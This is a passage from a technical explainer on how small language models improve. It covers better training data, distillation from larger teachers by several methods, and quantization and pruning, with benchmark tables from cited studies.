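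At first sight this contradicts the evidence that small models are catching up. But Zhang and colleagues also estimated the boundary for a fixed size of 13 billion parameters, and over the whole period it rose on both of the tests they compared:

| Test | Best attainable at 13 billion parameters, earliest | The same, latest | At fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% | Nearly stable |
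| MATH, hardest problems | 3% | 94% | Rising |

The two results fit together because a 13-billion-parameter model now gets much more training. LLaMA-13B trained on 1 trillion tokens, which took 7.8 × 10²² FLOP. Training a model of the same size on Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would take 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 36 times as much. On a test like MMLU-Pro, the small model scores higher because it is trained with more compute, while the score expected from a given amount of compute has barely changed. On MATH, the score expected from a given amount of compute has risen as well.

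A stable boundary still reflects progress if the models on it are getting smaller, because the Chinchilla formula predicts that using the same compute to train a smaller model will eventually give worse results. Developers seem to have improved their training recipes enough to offset that loss. But on the four stable tests, these models give little reason to think that the training compute needed for a given score has fallen much since 2024.

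The study counts only the compute used to pretrain each base model, so it leaves out the compute used for post-training and for any larger model that wrote some of the training text. It also covers only openly released models, so a recipe used by few developers, or only in closed models, could lie above the boundary.

### Better data

The constants in the Chinchilla formula depend on the training text as well as the model. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues in which higher-quality text lowered the best number of tokens per parameter. If a model learns more from each token, it needs fewer tokens, and the developer can use more of the compute to train a larger model.

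LLaMA-65B and Chinchilla come close to a natural experiment on the effect of training data, since they are almost the same size and were both trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. LLaMA was better at recalling trivia, with 73.0% on TriviaQA to Chinchilla's 64.6%, but scored four points lower on MMLU. Touvron and colleagues suspected that the MMLU gap arose because LLaMA's data included only 177 GB of books and academic papers, while DeepMind and Google had used up to 2 TB of books. This is plausible because MMLU consists of academic exam questions, but it remains a guess because the models differ in other ways too.

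Developers improve their data mainly by filtering it, usually with a small model that scores each page for quality or educational value, and by adding synthetic text written by other models. Microsoft's Phi series made the combination famous. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 350-million-parameter models on different collections of Python code. The score on HumanEval levelled off at about 12% with ordinary code. It reached 20% with filtered code and synthetic textbooks, and 45% after a short further round of training on synthetic exercises.

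The gain from 12% to 20% is the better evidence for data quality, though it is only about two standard errors. The larger gain, from 20% to 45%, is harder to interpret because the exercises involved writing short Python functions, as HumanEval does, so much of the gain may come from practice for the test. Later Phi models scored several points lower when Scale AI tested them on new school mathematics problems, as one would expect if some of their advantage came from training on problems similar to those in the tests.

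Alibaba has since used the same methods on a much larger scale. For Qwen3, it labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, subject and safety, and used experiments on small models to choose the mixture passage by passage. It extracted trillions of tokens from PDFs, using one model to read the pages and another to clean up the text. It also used three models of the previous generation, including specialists in mathematics and code, to generate trillions more tokens of textbooks, questions with answers, instructions and programs. Training began with over 30 trillion tokens of general text and continued with about 5 trillion that had a higher share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic material.

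Comparing Qwen3 with Qwen2.5, released about seven months earlier, gives a rough idea of what this achieved. Alibaba doubled the number of tokens from one generation to the next, so Qwen3-4B took about the same training compute as Qwen2.5-7B. It also ran both models through the same tests:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.2% | 73.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| GPQA | 36.4% | 36.9% |
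| MATH | 49.8% | 54.1% |
| MBPP (programming) | 63.4% | 67.0% |

With the corrected constants, going from 7 billion parameters to 4 billion raises the loss by 0.039, while doubling the training tokens from 18 trillion to 36 trillion lowers it by only 0.007. The extra text should therefore have offset about a sixth of the increase in loss from shrinking the model. Something else offset the rest and put the smaller model slightly ahead on most of these tests. Better data is the most likely cause, but Alibaba also changed the training schedule and made small changes to the architecture, and it hasn't published a full-scale comparison that changes only the data.

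Controlled experiments show how strongly a particular skill can depend on a small part of the data. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models on records of chess games and removed 90% of the replies to check from the training signal, leaving the games intact. The models then learned to escape from check only at a much later stage of general progress, measured by how well they predicted all the other moves. The delay was about the same for models of 10 million and 3 billion parameters. Removing an equal share of moves at random, which was tried only in the smallest models, made no difference.

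Some models had learned a lot about chess without ever being trained on replies to check. When the researchers restored this missing training signal, the models acquired the skill with less than 1% of the tokens that a new model needed, or 3% to 7.5% counting a short warm-up. The reduction grew as the models improved. A 7-billion-parameter language model picked up the programming language Rust in a similar way after the researchers had filtered most of it out of the training data.

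Marosi and Antal studied how well developers can keep dangerous skills out of a model, and they withheld data rather than selecting it for quality. But their results suggest why a developer might save mathematics and code data for late in training, as Alibaba did. A model that has already learned a great deal from general text may need relatively few examples to become good at a specific kind of problem. This would also help explain why a training recipe can raise mathematics scores so much faster than scores on broad knowledge tests, which don't depend on a single skill.

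Comparisons of training compute leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data. If a 72-billion-parameter model had generated Qwen3's synthetic data, each trillion tokens would have taken about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 40% of the compute used to train Qwen3-1.7B. Alibaba could divide that compute across the whole Qwen3 series, and smaller models may have generated much of the data using less compute. Even so, part of the smallest models' ability comes from computation done by other models.

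## Training a small model on a larger one's outputs

Alibaba trained the small Qwen3 models partly on text written by larger models. Distillation goes further by training a small model, the *student*, to imitate a particular larger one, the *teacher*. The student can learn to match the teacher's probabilities, train on the teacher's answers, or write its own answers for the teacher to grade. Each method gives the student information that ordinary text lacks.

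### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Ordinary text provides only one right answer at each position, the token that came next. A trained model's probabilities contain more information because they also rank all the other tokens. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) give the example of an image classifier shown a picture of a BMW. It should give "garbage truck" a very low probability and "carrot" a far lower one. A smaller model trained on both probabilities learns something about which things resemble each other.

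To produce probabilities, a model first calculates a raw score for each token, called a logit. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the *temperature*, normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so unlikely tokens have more influence on training. The developer calculates the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q at the same temperature, then adjusts the student to reduce

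T² × Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two models agree exactly. The factor T² keeps the adjustments about the same size when the developer changes the temperature.

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", the next word is "mat", and the vocabulary has only three words. The teacher's logits for "mat", "sofa" and "moon" are 4, 2 and −1, and the student's are 3, 0 and 1.

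| Word | Teacher, T = 1 | Student, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 87.6% | 84.4% | 69.0% | 62.9% |
| sofa | 11.8% | 4.2% | 25.4% | 14.0% |
| moon | 0.6% | 11.4% | 5.7% | 23.1% |

In ordinary training, the student's loss is −ln 0.844, or 0.17, and the adjustment raises the probability of "mat" and lowers that of both other words. "Sofa" is also a reasonable continuation, and the student's probability for it is already too low. Training on the teacher's probabilities instead raises "sofa" from 4.2% towards 11.8% and lowers only "moon". The KL divergence is 0.14 at T = 1. At T = 2 the full expression is 0.54, and more of it depends on the two unlikely words.

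Hinton and colleagues tested training on a larger model's outputs with handwritten digits. A small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after learning to match a larger network, which itself made 67. They also trained a speech model on only 3% of its usual data. It classified 44.5% of sound frames correctly when trained on ordinary labels and 57.0% when trained on the probabilities produced by a teacher model, close to the 58.9% it reached with all the data. The speech model needed fewer examples only because the teacher had trained on the full data.

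### Training on the teacher's written answers

Many companies that sell access to a model return only text, so a developer using such a model as the teacher can't train the student to match its probabilities. The developer can still collect the teacher's answers and train the student on them as ordinary text. That text contains only the token the teacher produced at each position, without the ranking of the alternatives.

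The larger model's answers contain full solutions to the problems the developer has chosen, including intermediate steps, checks and corrections. Ordinary web text often lacks such solutions. The developer can also check the final answers and discard incorrect solutions.

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes the best-known example. The Chinese company DeepSeek used R1, its reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, to produce 800,000 samples. It then fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, in two or three passes through those samples. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on these smaller models, although it expected that doing so would have improved them a lot.

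A weakness of this method is that the student only practices continuing text the teacher wrote. When it generates text on its own, it eventually makes a mistake the teacher wouldn't have made, and its training includes few examples of how to recover.

### Grading the student's own attempts

In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the answers, and the teacher calculates its own probabilities for the next token at every position. The developer then adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, so the student learns what the teacher would have written next after the student's own mistakes.

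Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own attempts, but it often gives a single reward for a whole answer. If a 5,000-token solution is wrong, the reward doesn't indicate which step failed. A teacher model provides a separate correction for each of the 5,000 tokens.

For this stage, developers often use the *reverse* KL divergence, which swaps p and q. In the example above, it is 0.26, almost twice the ordinary divergence, because the student gives 11.4% to "moon", a word to which the teacher gives a very low probability. The reverse divergence penalizes a student for writing things the teacher would be unlikely to write, whereas the ordinary one mainly penalizes it for giving too little probability to the teacher's likely words.

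Many developers use the two kinds of training in sequence. Alibaba first trained its six smaller Qwen3 models on answers from larger ones, then had Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 grade their attempts. Alibaba did the same for small models that also process images, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) describes a similar process with a 4-billion-parameter student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher. The student trained on 20,000 written solutions with the ordinary divergence, then made four attempts at each of 50,000 problems and trained on those attempts with the reverse divergence.

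Grading takes little time because the teacher can process a finished answer all at once, whereas the student has to generate it token by token. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a training step took 868 seconds with one model grading and 1,043 seconds with three.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

*Distillation Scaling Laws* provides the most systematic evidence on training students to match a teacher's probabilities. A team at Apple trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In one set of experiments, the team kept each of six teachers fixed and varied the students' sizes and training lengths. In another, it kept four students fixed and varied the teachers. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities, at a temperature of T = 1, the setting that had worked best in preliminary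 tests.

One study found that a teacher's size and training length affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained for a long time is as useful as a large one trained briefly if both predict text equally well.

In the team's formula, the student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a gap. The gap shrinks as the student gets more parameters or training tokens, and grows as the teacher improves relative to what the student could have achieved by ordinary training. The formula predicted the measured losses to within about 1%.

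Whether distillation is worthwhile depends on what the developer counts as its cost. The full compute has three parts:

6 × student parameters × student tokens + 2 × teacher parameters × student tokens + 6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens.

The first part of the compute is for training the student, the second is for running the teacher on the student's training text, and the third is for training the teacher. The next table shows these amounts for a 7-billion-parameter student and a 70-billion-parameter teacher, each trained on 2 trillion tokens. The last column shows how many tokens the developer could have trained the student on without a teacher, using the same compute.

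| What the developer counts | Compute (FLOP) | Ordinary training for the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 0.8 × 10²³ | 2 trillion tokens |
| Training the student and running the teacher | 3.6 × 10²³ | 8.7 trillion tokens |
| Training both, with stored teacher probabilities | 9.2 × 10²³ | 22 trillion tokens |
| Training both and running the teacher | 12.0 × 10²³ | 29 trillion tokens |

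If only the student's training counts toward the budget, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training when the budget is modest. Ordinary training catches up when the budget is larger, because a student with enough text can learn everything its size allows, while an imperfect teacher's probabilities limit what it can learn. The larger the student, the larger the budget ordinary training needs to catch up.

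Ordinary training always gives a lower loss than distillation if the teacher's training counts toward the total compute. The team considers this unsurprising, since otherwise a model would learn text better by imitating another model of it than by training on it directly. A developer who wants a single small model and has no teacher should therefore train it directly. Distillation makes sense if the teacher already exists, will teach several students, or will also serve customers.

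This dependence on budget may explain why developers have reported conflicting results. Distillation during pretraining improved Google's Gemma models and Apple's models, but the Apple team cites a 2024 study in which distilled models were worse.

The formula is only a rough guide to current practice. The longest runs used 512 billion tokens, about 1/70 of Qwen3's 36 trillion. The formula predicts loss on web text, so it provides little evidence about mathematics or coding, where teachers seem to help most.

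### Why a stronger teacher can give a worse student

In the Apple experiments, improving the teacher lowered the student's loss up to a point, after which the loss began to rise again. Researchers call this the *capacity gap*. The divergence between teacher and student kept growing as the teachers improved, so better teachers were harder to imitate.

A plausible explanation is that a strong teacher's probabilities depend on subtle patterns that the student can't learn. Training still penalizes the student for every mismatch, and the changes that reduce the total penalty may not be the ones that best predict the text. A weaker teacher's probabilities are less accurate, but the student can learn them.

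The gap depends on training as well as size. In the formula, the turning point comes at a certain ratio of the teacher's loss to the loss the student would reach by ordinary training. A teacher can therefore be too strong for a student of its own size that has had much less training. A student that is larger or trained for longer can use a better teacher.

*Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment with logic puzzles. The researchers improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on 1,000 of the improved model's correct answers. The copy matched the improved model without reinforcement learning. The researchers also trained a copy on DeepSeek-R1's answers to the same questions. They concluded that the first copy had done well because of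 which model wrote the answers, not because of how difficult the questions were.

That evidence covers one narrow task. DeepSeek trained six student models on R1's outputs, and the Qwen students' scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rise with size, from 28.9% at 1.5 billion parameters to 72.6% at 32 billion. Because all six learned from R1, the results don't show whether the smallest would have learned more from a weaker teacher.

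### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of its 32-billion-parameter student, by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science for more than 10,000 steps. The model made 512 attempts per step, or over 5 million attempts.

The distilled version scored higher than the version trained by reinforcement learning on every test in the comparison. The scores were 72.6% against 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 57.2% against 40.2% on the programming test LiveCodeBench. The gaps were smaller on GPQA Diamond (62.1% against 55.0%) and MATH-500 (94.3% against 91.6%).

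Reinforcement learning was even less successful in DeepSeek's early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. As their answers got longer, the models began to repeat themselves, and their AIME scores didn't improve much. This is probably because reinforcement learning can only reward good reasoning that a model already produces sometimes, while a teacher's solutions show it what good reasoning looks like. But a later reinforcement learning run raised Qwen2-Math-7B to 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version Alibaba had released as an assistant.

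The *Qwen3 Technical Report* contains a more controlled comparison. Alibaba started from one 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on teachers' written answers, and continued its training on mathematics and code in two different ways:

| Test | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8% | 55.5% | 65.5% |
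| MATH-500 | 92.4% | 94.8% | 97.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 42.0% | 52.9% | 60.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation produced larger gains than reinforcement learning on all five tests and used a tenth of the GPU time. On AIME 2024, distillation added 19.4 points, compared with 12.6.

Alibaba has much weaker evidence for its further claim that distillation extended the range of problems the model could solve. After distillation, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning left both shares unchanged. Each contest has 30 problems, so each increase is one extra problem.

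Both comparisons come from companies that had already chosen distillation for their small models and may not have tuned the alternative as carefully. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, a review from August 2026, still attributes DeepSeek's result to the project's own report. Much of the newer research compares kinds of distillation. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026), for example, compares on-policy distillation with training on written answers, using a 30-billion-parameter teacher and students of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work from as late as October 2026 on images, long texts and safety in several languages.

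Distillation still relies on reinforcement learning to train the teachers. Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 went from 70.1% to 85.1% on AIME 2024 over 170 steps of reinforcement learning. Distillation can pass some of that improvement on to a small model with little compute.

### Whether students learn ability or style

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers and claimed that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitation models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

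On benchmarks, the imitations scored no higher than the models they started from, and sometimes lower. On Natural Questions, which tests facts that people look up, ChatGPT scored 31. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fell from 20 to 15 after training on the conversations, and the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 17 to 10.

The imitations had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation did 81% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers who didn't know the subject or check the facts could easily mistake this style for ability.

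Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to use that knowledge. In their experiments, a larger base model helped much more than extra imitation data. They also warned that training a model on facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess.

DeepSeek's student models show that training on a larger model's outputs can transfer more than style. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek measured GPT-4o at 9.3%. Software marks these answers as right or wrong, so copying a larger model's style doesn't raise the score. DeepSeek-R1-Distill was also the main exception in Wang and Heckel's experiment, where it kept its lead after every model had been trained for the test.

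DeepSeek likely succeeded for several reasons. R1's solutions include the work that leads to a conclusion, whereas ChatGPT's answers usually present just the conclusion, so a student model that copies how R1 writes also copies its method. DeepSeek also started from base models much stronger than LLaMA, two of them specialized for mathematics. It probably used far more data too, since even at 2,000 tokens each, 800,000 samples would total 1.6 billion tokens, over ten times the largest amount in the 2023 experiments.

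The 2023 study had already found that imitation works on a narrow task. When the researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose from 20 to 27, closing most of the gap to ChatGPT's 31.

So the objection may still apply to abilities that the teacher's samples don't cover well. Alibaba tested DeepSeek's students on a much wider range of tasks than DeepSeek did:

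| Test | R1, 671B | R1 student, 32B | R1 student, 1.5B | GPT-4o (Nov 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 97.3 | 94.3 | 83.9 | 77.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 28.9 | 11.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0 | 49.6 | 22.8 | 7.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 78.7 | 69.6 | 4.9 | 27.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (academic knowledge) | 92.9 | 88.2 | 45.4 | 87.0 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 92.3 | 60.8 | 4.5 | 85.3 |
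| Multi-IF (instructions in several languages) | 67.7 | 31.3 | 13.3 | 65.6 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter student beats GPT-4o on all three mathematics tests but is far behind on everything else. Even its reasoning seems narrow, since it solves 84% of MATH-500 but only 5% of the logic puzzles. The 32-billion-parameter student comes close to R1 in mathematics and academic knowledge but gets less than half R1's score on Multi-IF.

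The larger student was also further behind its teacher on the newer contest. It reached 91% of the teacher's score on AIME 2024 but only 71% on AIME 2025, which took place after DeepSeek released both models. Each contest has only 30 problems, so some of that difference could be chance.

Small students can do better than these gaps suggest. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, which also learned from larger models, scored 63.2 on ZebraLogic, 43.1 on Arena-Hard and 51.2 on Multi-IF. It had better pretraining, but its post-training also covered a broader range of tasks. This fits the 2023 finding that imitation improves a model mainly on the kinds of tasks in the imitation data.

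### The cost of the teacher

The 1,800 GPU hours in Alibaba's comparison cover only the last stage of training the 8-billion-parameter student. By the 6ND rule, pretraining the student on 36 trillion tokens had already taken about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and pretraining either of the possible teachers would have taken at least 4.7 × 10²⁴. Even if each GPU continuously performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, 1,800 GPU hours would come to 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1/700 of the teacher's pretraining.

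*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the post-training that produced R1 and its training samples took 147,000 GPU hours and cost about $294,000. These figures exclude the pretraining of the 671-billion-parameter base model.

Developers can spread the compute used for a teacher over many students. In the earlier example with a 70-billion-parameter teacher, a single student takes 12 × 10²³ FLOP, counting all the compute. If ten students share the teacher and its stored probabilities, the total falls to 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP per student. DeepSeek and Alibaba each made six students. Both also released their teachers, which others can download and run without having to train them.

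If an 8-billion-parameter student solves a problem that used to take a much larger model, then 8 billion parameters are enough for that ability, regardless of who paid for the teacher. But the student's low training cost doesn't show that a developer could have reached the same ability cheaply without a large model. DeepSeek similarly concludes from its own comparison that distillation is economical and effective, but that surpassing today's teachers may still take larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

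## Shrinking a finished model by pruning and quantization

A developer can shrink a finished model without training a new one from scratch. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, and pruning removes parameters. Both are meant to preserve as much of the model's ability as possible, whereas longer training and better data make a small model more capable. Quantization doesn't change the parameter count, so storing a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits instead of 16 can cut its memory use to a quarter but doesn't increase its capability per parameter.

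### How quantization works

Software usually quantizes parameters in small groups, often of 128. It finds the smallest and largest values in the group, divides the range between them into equal steps, and replaces each value with the number of the nearest step. With b bits there are 2ᵇ possible values, so

step = (largest − smallest) / (2ᵇ − 1).

For a group of four weights with a range of 0.75, the quantization step is 0.05 at 4 bits and about 0.107 at 3 bits.

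| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | −0.30 | −0.03 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Number stored at 4 bits | 0 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Weight the model then uses | −0.30 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Number stored at 3 bits | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Weight the model then uses | −0.30 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

At 4 bits the errors are at most 0.02, but at 3 bits the second weight changes sign. A single extreme value also makes rounding much less accurate. If the fourth weight were 3.00, the 4-bit step would be 0.22, coarser than the 3-bit step in the table. The software therefore divides the weights into small groups, each with its own range. Storing each group's step and smallest value at 16 bits each adds a quarter of a bit per weight for groups of 128 weights.

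The two most common methods, GPTQ and AWQ, improve on plain rounding. GPTQ rounds the weights layer by layer in a way meant to keep each layer's output close to the original. AWQ runs sample text through the model to find the weights that matter most, then rescales them so that rounding distorts them less.

A 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 GB at 16 bits, 32 GB at 8 bits and 16 GB at 4 bits. Actual quantized files are somewhat larger, because developers usually leave a few parts of the model at 16 bits. In *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B shrank from 15.0 GB to 5.4 GB at 4 bits, a factor of 2.8. Quantizing the weights alone doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. Developers can also round the numbers that pass between layers (the activations) and the stored results for earlier tokens, but this is riskier.

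### Training with rounding in the loop

Rounding a finished model is quick. Von Rad and colleagues converted the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 4 bits in 10 to 17 minutes. The slower alternative is *quantization-aware training*, in which the model makes predictions with rounded parameters while the training algorithm adjusts an unrounded copy. The algorithm can then find values that still work well after rounding.

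OpenAI released gpt-oss-20B in August 2025 with most of its weights in a 4-bit format. Every 32 of these weights share an 8-bit scale, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight. OpenAI post-trained the model in this format, so its published scores already include any loss from rounding. The model runs in 16 GB of memory, while its parameters alone would need about 42 GB at 16 bits each.

Developers can also use 4-bit arithmetic from the start of pretraining, but *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that models trained this way on invented biographies and web text were slower to learn facts that appeared rarely in their training data. The researchers didn't test whether this effect makes finished models less reliable on obscure subjects.

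### Reasoning at 8, 4 and 3 bits

Rounding errors could build up over a long chain of reasoning, so reasoning models are a demanding test of quantization. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, quantized the Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. At 8 bits, the best method lowered scores by less than a point at every model size, even when activations and stored results were rounded as well as weights. The next table gives average scores on five tests of mathematics, science and programming when only the weights are rounded.

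| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits, AWQ | 4 bits, GPTQ | 3 bits, AWQ | 3 bits, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 32.1 | 38.1 |
| 7 billion | 63.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 56.5 | 58.8 |
| 14 billion | 71.9 | 69.9 | 70.3 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| 32 billion | 74.5 | 73.7 | 72.7 | 71.3 | 69.7 |

Most models lose one or two points at 4 bits, which is close to the noise in such tests. At 3 bits the losses are unmistakable, and the smallest model loses the most. Liu and colleagues also found that scores tend to fall more on harder tests than on easy ones.

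Some of the accuracy lost at 3 bits comes from models abandoning right answers they have already reached. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, found that 3-bit AWQ cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 from 85.6% to 47.0% and lengthened its average answer from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. In 52% of its failures, the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it, compared with 26% at 16 bits. Rounding had the largest effect where the model's prediction of the next token was already uncertain, and there it made words such as "wait" and "alternatively" more likely. Lowering the probability of 50 such tokens raised accuracy by up to 14 points.

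So the 3-bit model could still do more of the mathematics than its score showed. But without this correction, its answers are worse and take 4.5 times as many tokens, which would cancel most of the savings from reading fewer bytes per token.

### Knowledge, long texts and other languages

Von Rad and colleagues conclude that compression preserves factual knowledge better than reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.4% on MMLU at 16 bits and 61.2% at 4 bits with AWQ, while its MATH-500 score fell from 30.2% to 22.0%. However, their knowledge tests are multiple-choice, and a model may recognize an answer it could no longer produce by itself. The researchers also suggest that knowledge holds up well because developers of compression methods have long judged their work by tests like MMLU.

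Quantization looks more harmful in studies that ask for facts without offering answer options. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026), models were tested on 2,000 trivia and search questions with their activations rounded to 4 bits. A model was far more likely to lose an answer if few of the other models in the study knew it. In *Bits and Memories* (2026), a 410-million-parameter model rounded to 4 bits lost nearly three-quarters of the passages it had memorized but slightly less than half of what the researchers measured as general ability.

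*Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B* (2026) went further, limiting each weight to three values, or about 1.6 bits. The model kept 85% of its above-chance performance on BoolQ, where the answer is in the passage provided, but only 50% on MMLU.

These last three results come from rounded activations, a very small model and an extreme bit-width, so they probably overstate how much knowledge an ordinary 4-bit model loses. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) reports a more typical case, in which models with 7 to 72 billion parameters wrote biographies. Their factual scores changed by less than a point at 8 bits and fell by 1.3 to 2.1 points at 4 bits. Much of that drop came from answers with no checkable claims. With a 4-bit format called NF4, Llama 3.1 70B gave such answers 52% of the time, up from 29%.

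Quantization does more harm on long texts. Mekala and colleagues hid facts in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and asked the models to find them. The 8-bit models did about as well as the originals, but the 4-bit ones got worse as the text grew longer. The effect varied widely between models. With NF4, a 4-bit format, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on the multilingual version of the test, while Qwen2.5 72B gained 0.6.

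That test covered 26 languages, and rounding did more harm outside English. Depending on the 4-bit method, accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points in English. With NF4, it fell by 14 points in other widely used languages and by 8 in those with little text online. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) reports that 4-bit versions of the newer Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models, tested in eight languages, sometimes failed to give a valid answer in less common languages and some non-Latin scripts. But von Rad and colleagues found no consistent extra loss in less common languages, so the size of this effect is still unclear.

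### Heavily trained models lose more

The small models that match large predecessors have trained on far more tokens per parameter, and this seems to make them harder to quantize. Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added a term for rounding to the usual formula for loss:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + loss from rounding.

For a model of fixed size, the third term shrinks as the number of training tokens D grows, but the loss from rounding increases. Past some point, further training makes the rounded model worse, even though the original is still improving. This is probably because a heavily trained model relies on more precise parameter values.

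*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports the same pattern in a different set of models. The loss added by rounding is proportional to D^0.53, so training on ten times as many tokens would multiply it by 3.4. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, going from 1 trillion tokens to 10 trillion lowers the data term by 0.048. If rounding added 0.02 to the loss at 1 trillion tokens, it would add 0.068 at 10 trillion, and the increase would cancel the gain from the extra data. This extrapolates far beyond the measurements, which stopped at about 206 billion tokens.

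Quantization still adds to a model's loss under quantization-aware training. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) describes models with 74 to 595 million parameters, trained on 10 to 100 billion tokens with 4-bit weights and activations. The extra loss rose with the number of training tokens and fell with model size.

Liu and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since the smallest model, which had the most training per parameter, lost by far the most at 3 bits. But tokens per parameter can't fully explain the losses. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 2,600 tokens per parameter and Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,900, yet in von Rad and colleagues' tests at 4 bits, the Qwen model kept 95% to 99% of its reasoning score and the Llama model only 81% to 87%. For now, the law predicts the direction of the effect better than it predicts how much a particular model will lose.

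### Pruning weights, layers and widths

The simplest kind of pruning sets individual weights to zero. Methods such as Wanda and SparseGPT run sample text through the model to estimate which weights matter least, then remove perhaps half of them. Because the zeros are scattered, the file shrinks only if the software uses a special format, and chips gain little speed. Some chips can skip the zeros if the method removes exactly two of every four consecutive weights. In von Rad and colleagues' tests, this pattern raised speed by about 70%, but with Wanda, the Llama model's score on GSM8K's school word problems fell from 76.8% to 4.4%.

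Developers can also remove whole parts of the network. Depth pruning removes complete layers, while width pruning keeps all the layers but makes each one narrower, for example by removing some units from the feed-forward blocks. Both produce an ordinary smaller model that needs less memory and arithmetic on any machine. Cutting so much at once damages the model badly, so the developer has to retrain it.

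### NVIDIA's Minitron

The best-known recipe of this kind is NVIDIA's Minitron, introduced in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024). NVIDIA trained only the largest model in the family, with 15 billion parameters, from scratch. It pruned that model to 8 billion and 4 billion parameters, then retrained the smaller versions to match the original's probabilities. For models of this size, width pruning worked better than depth pruning.

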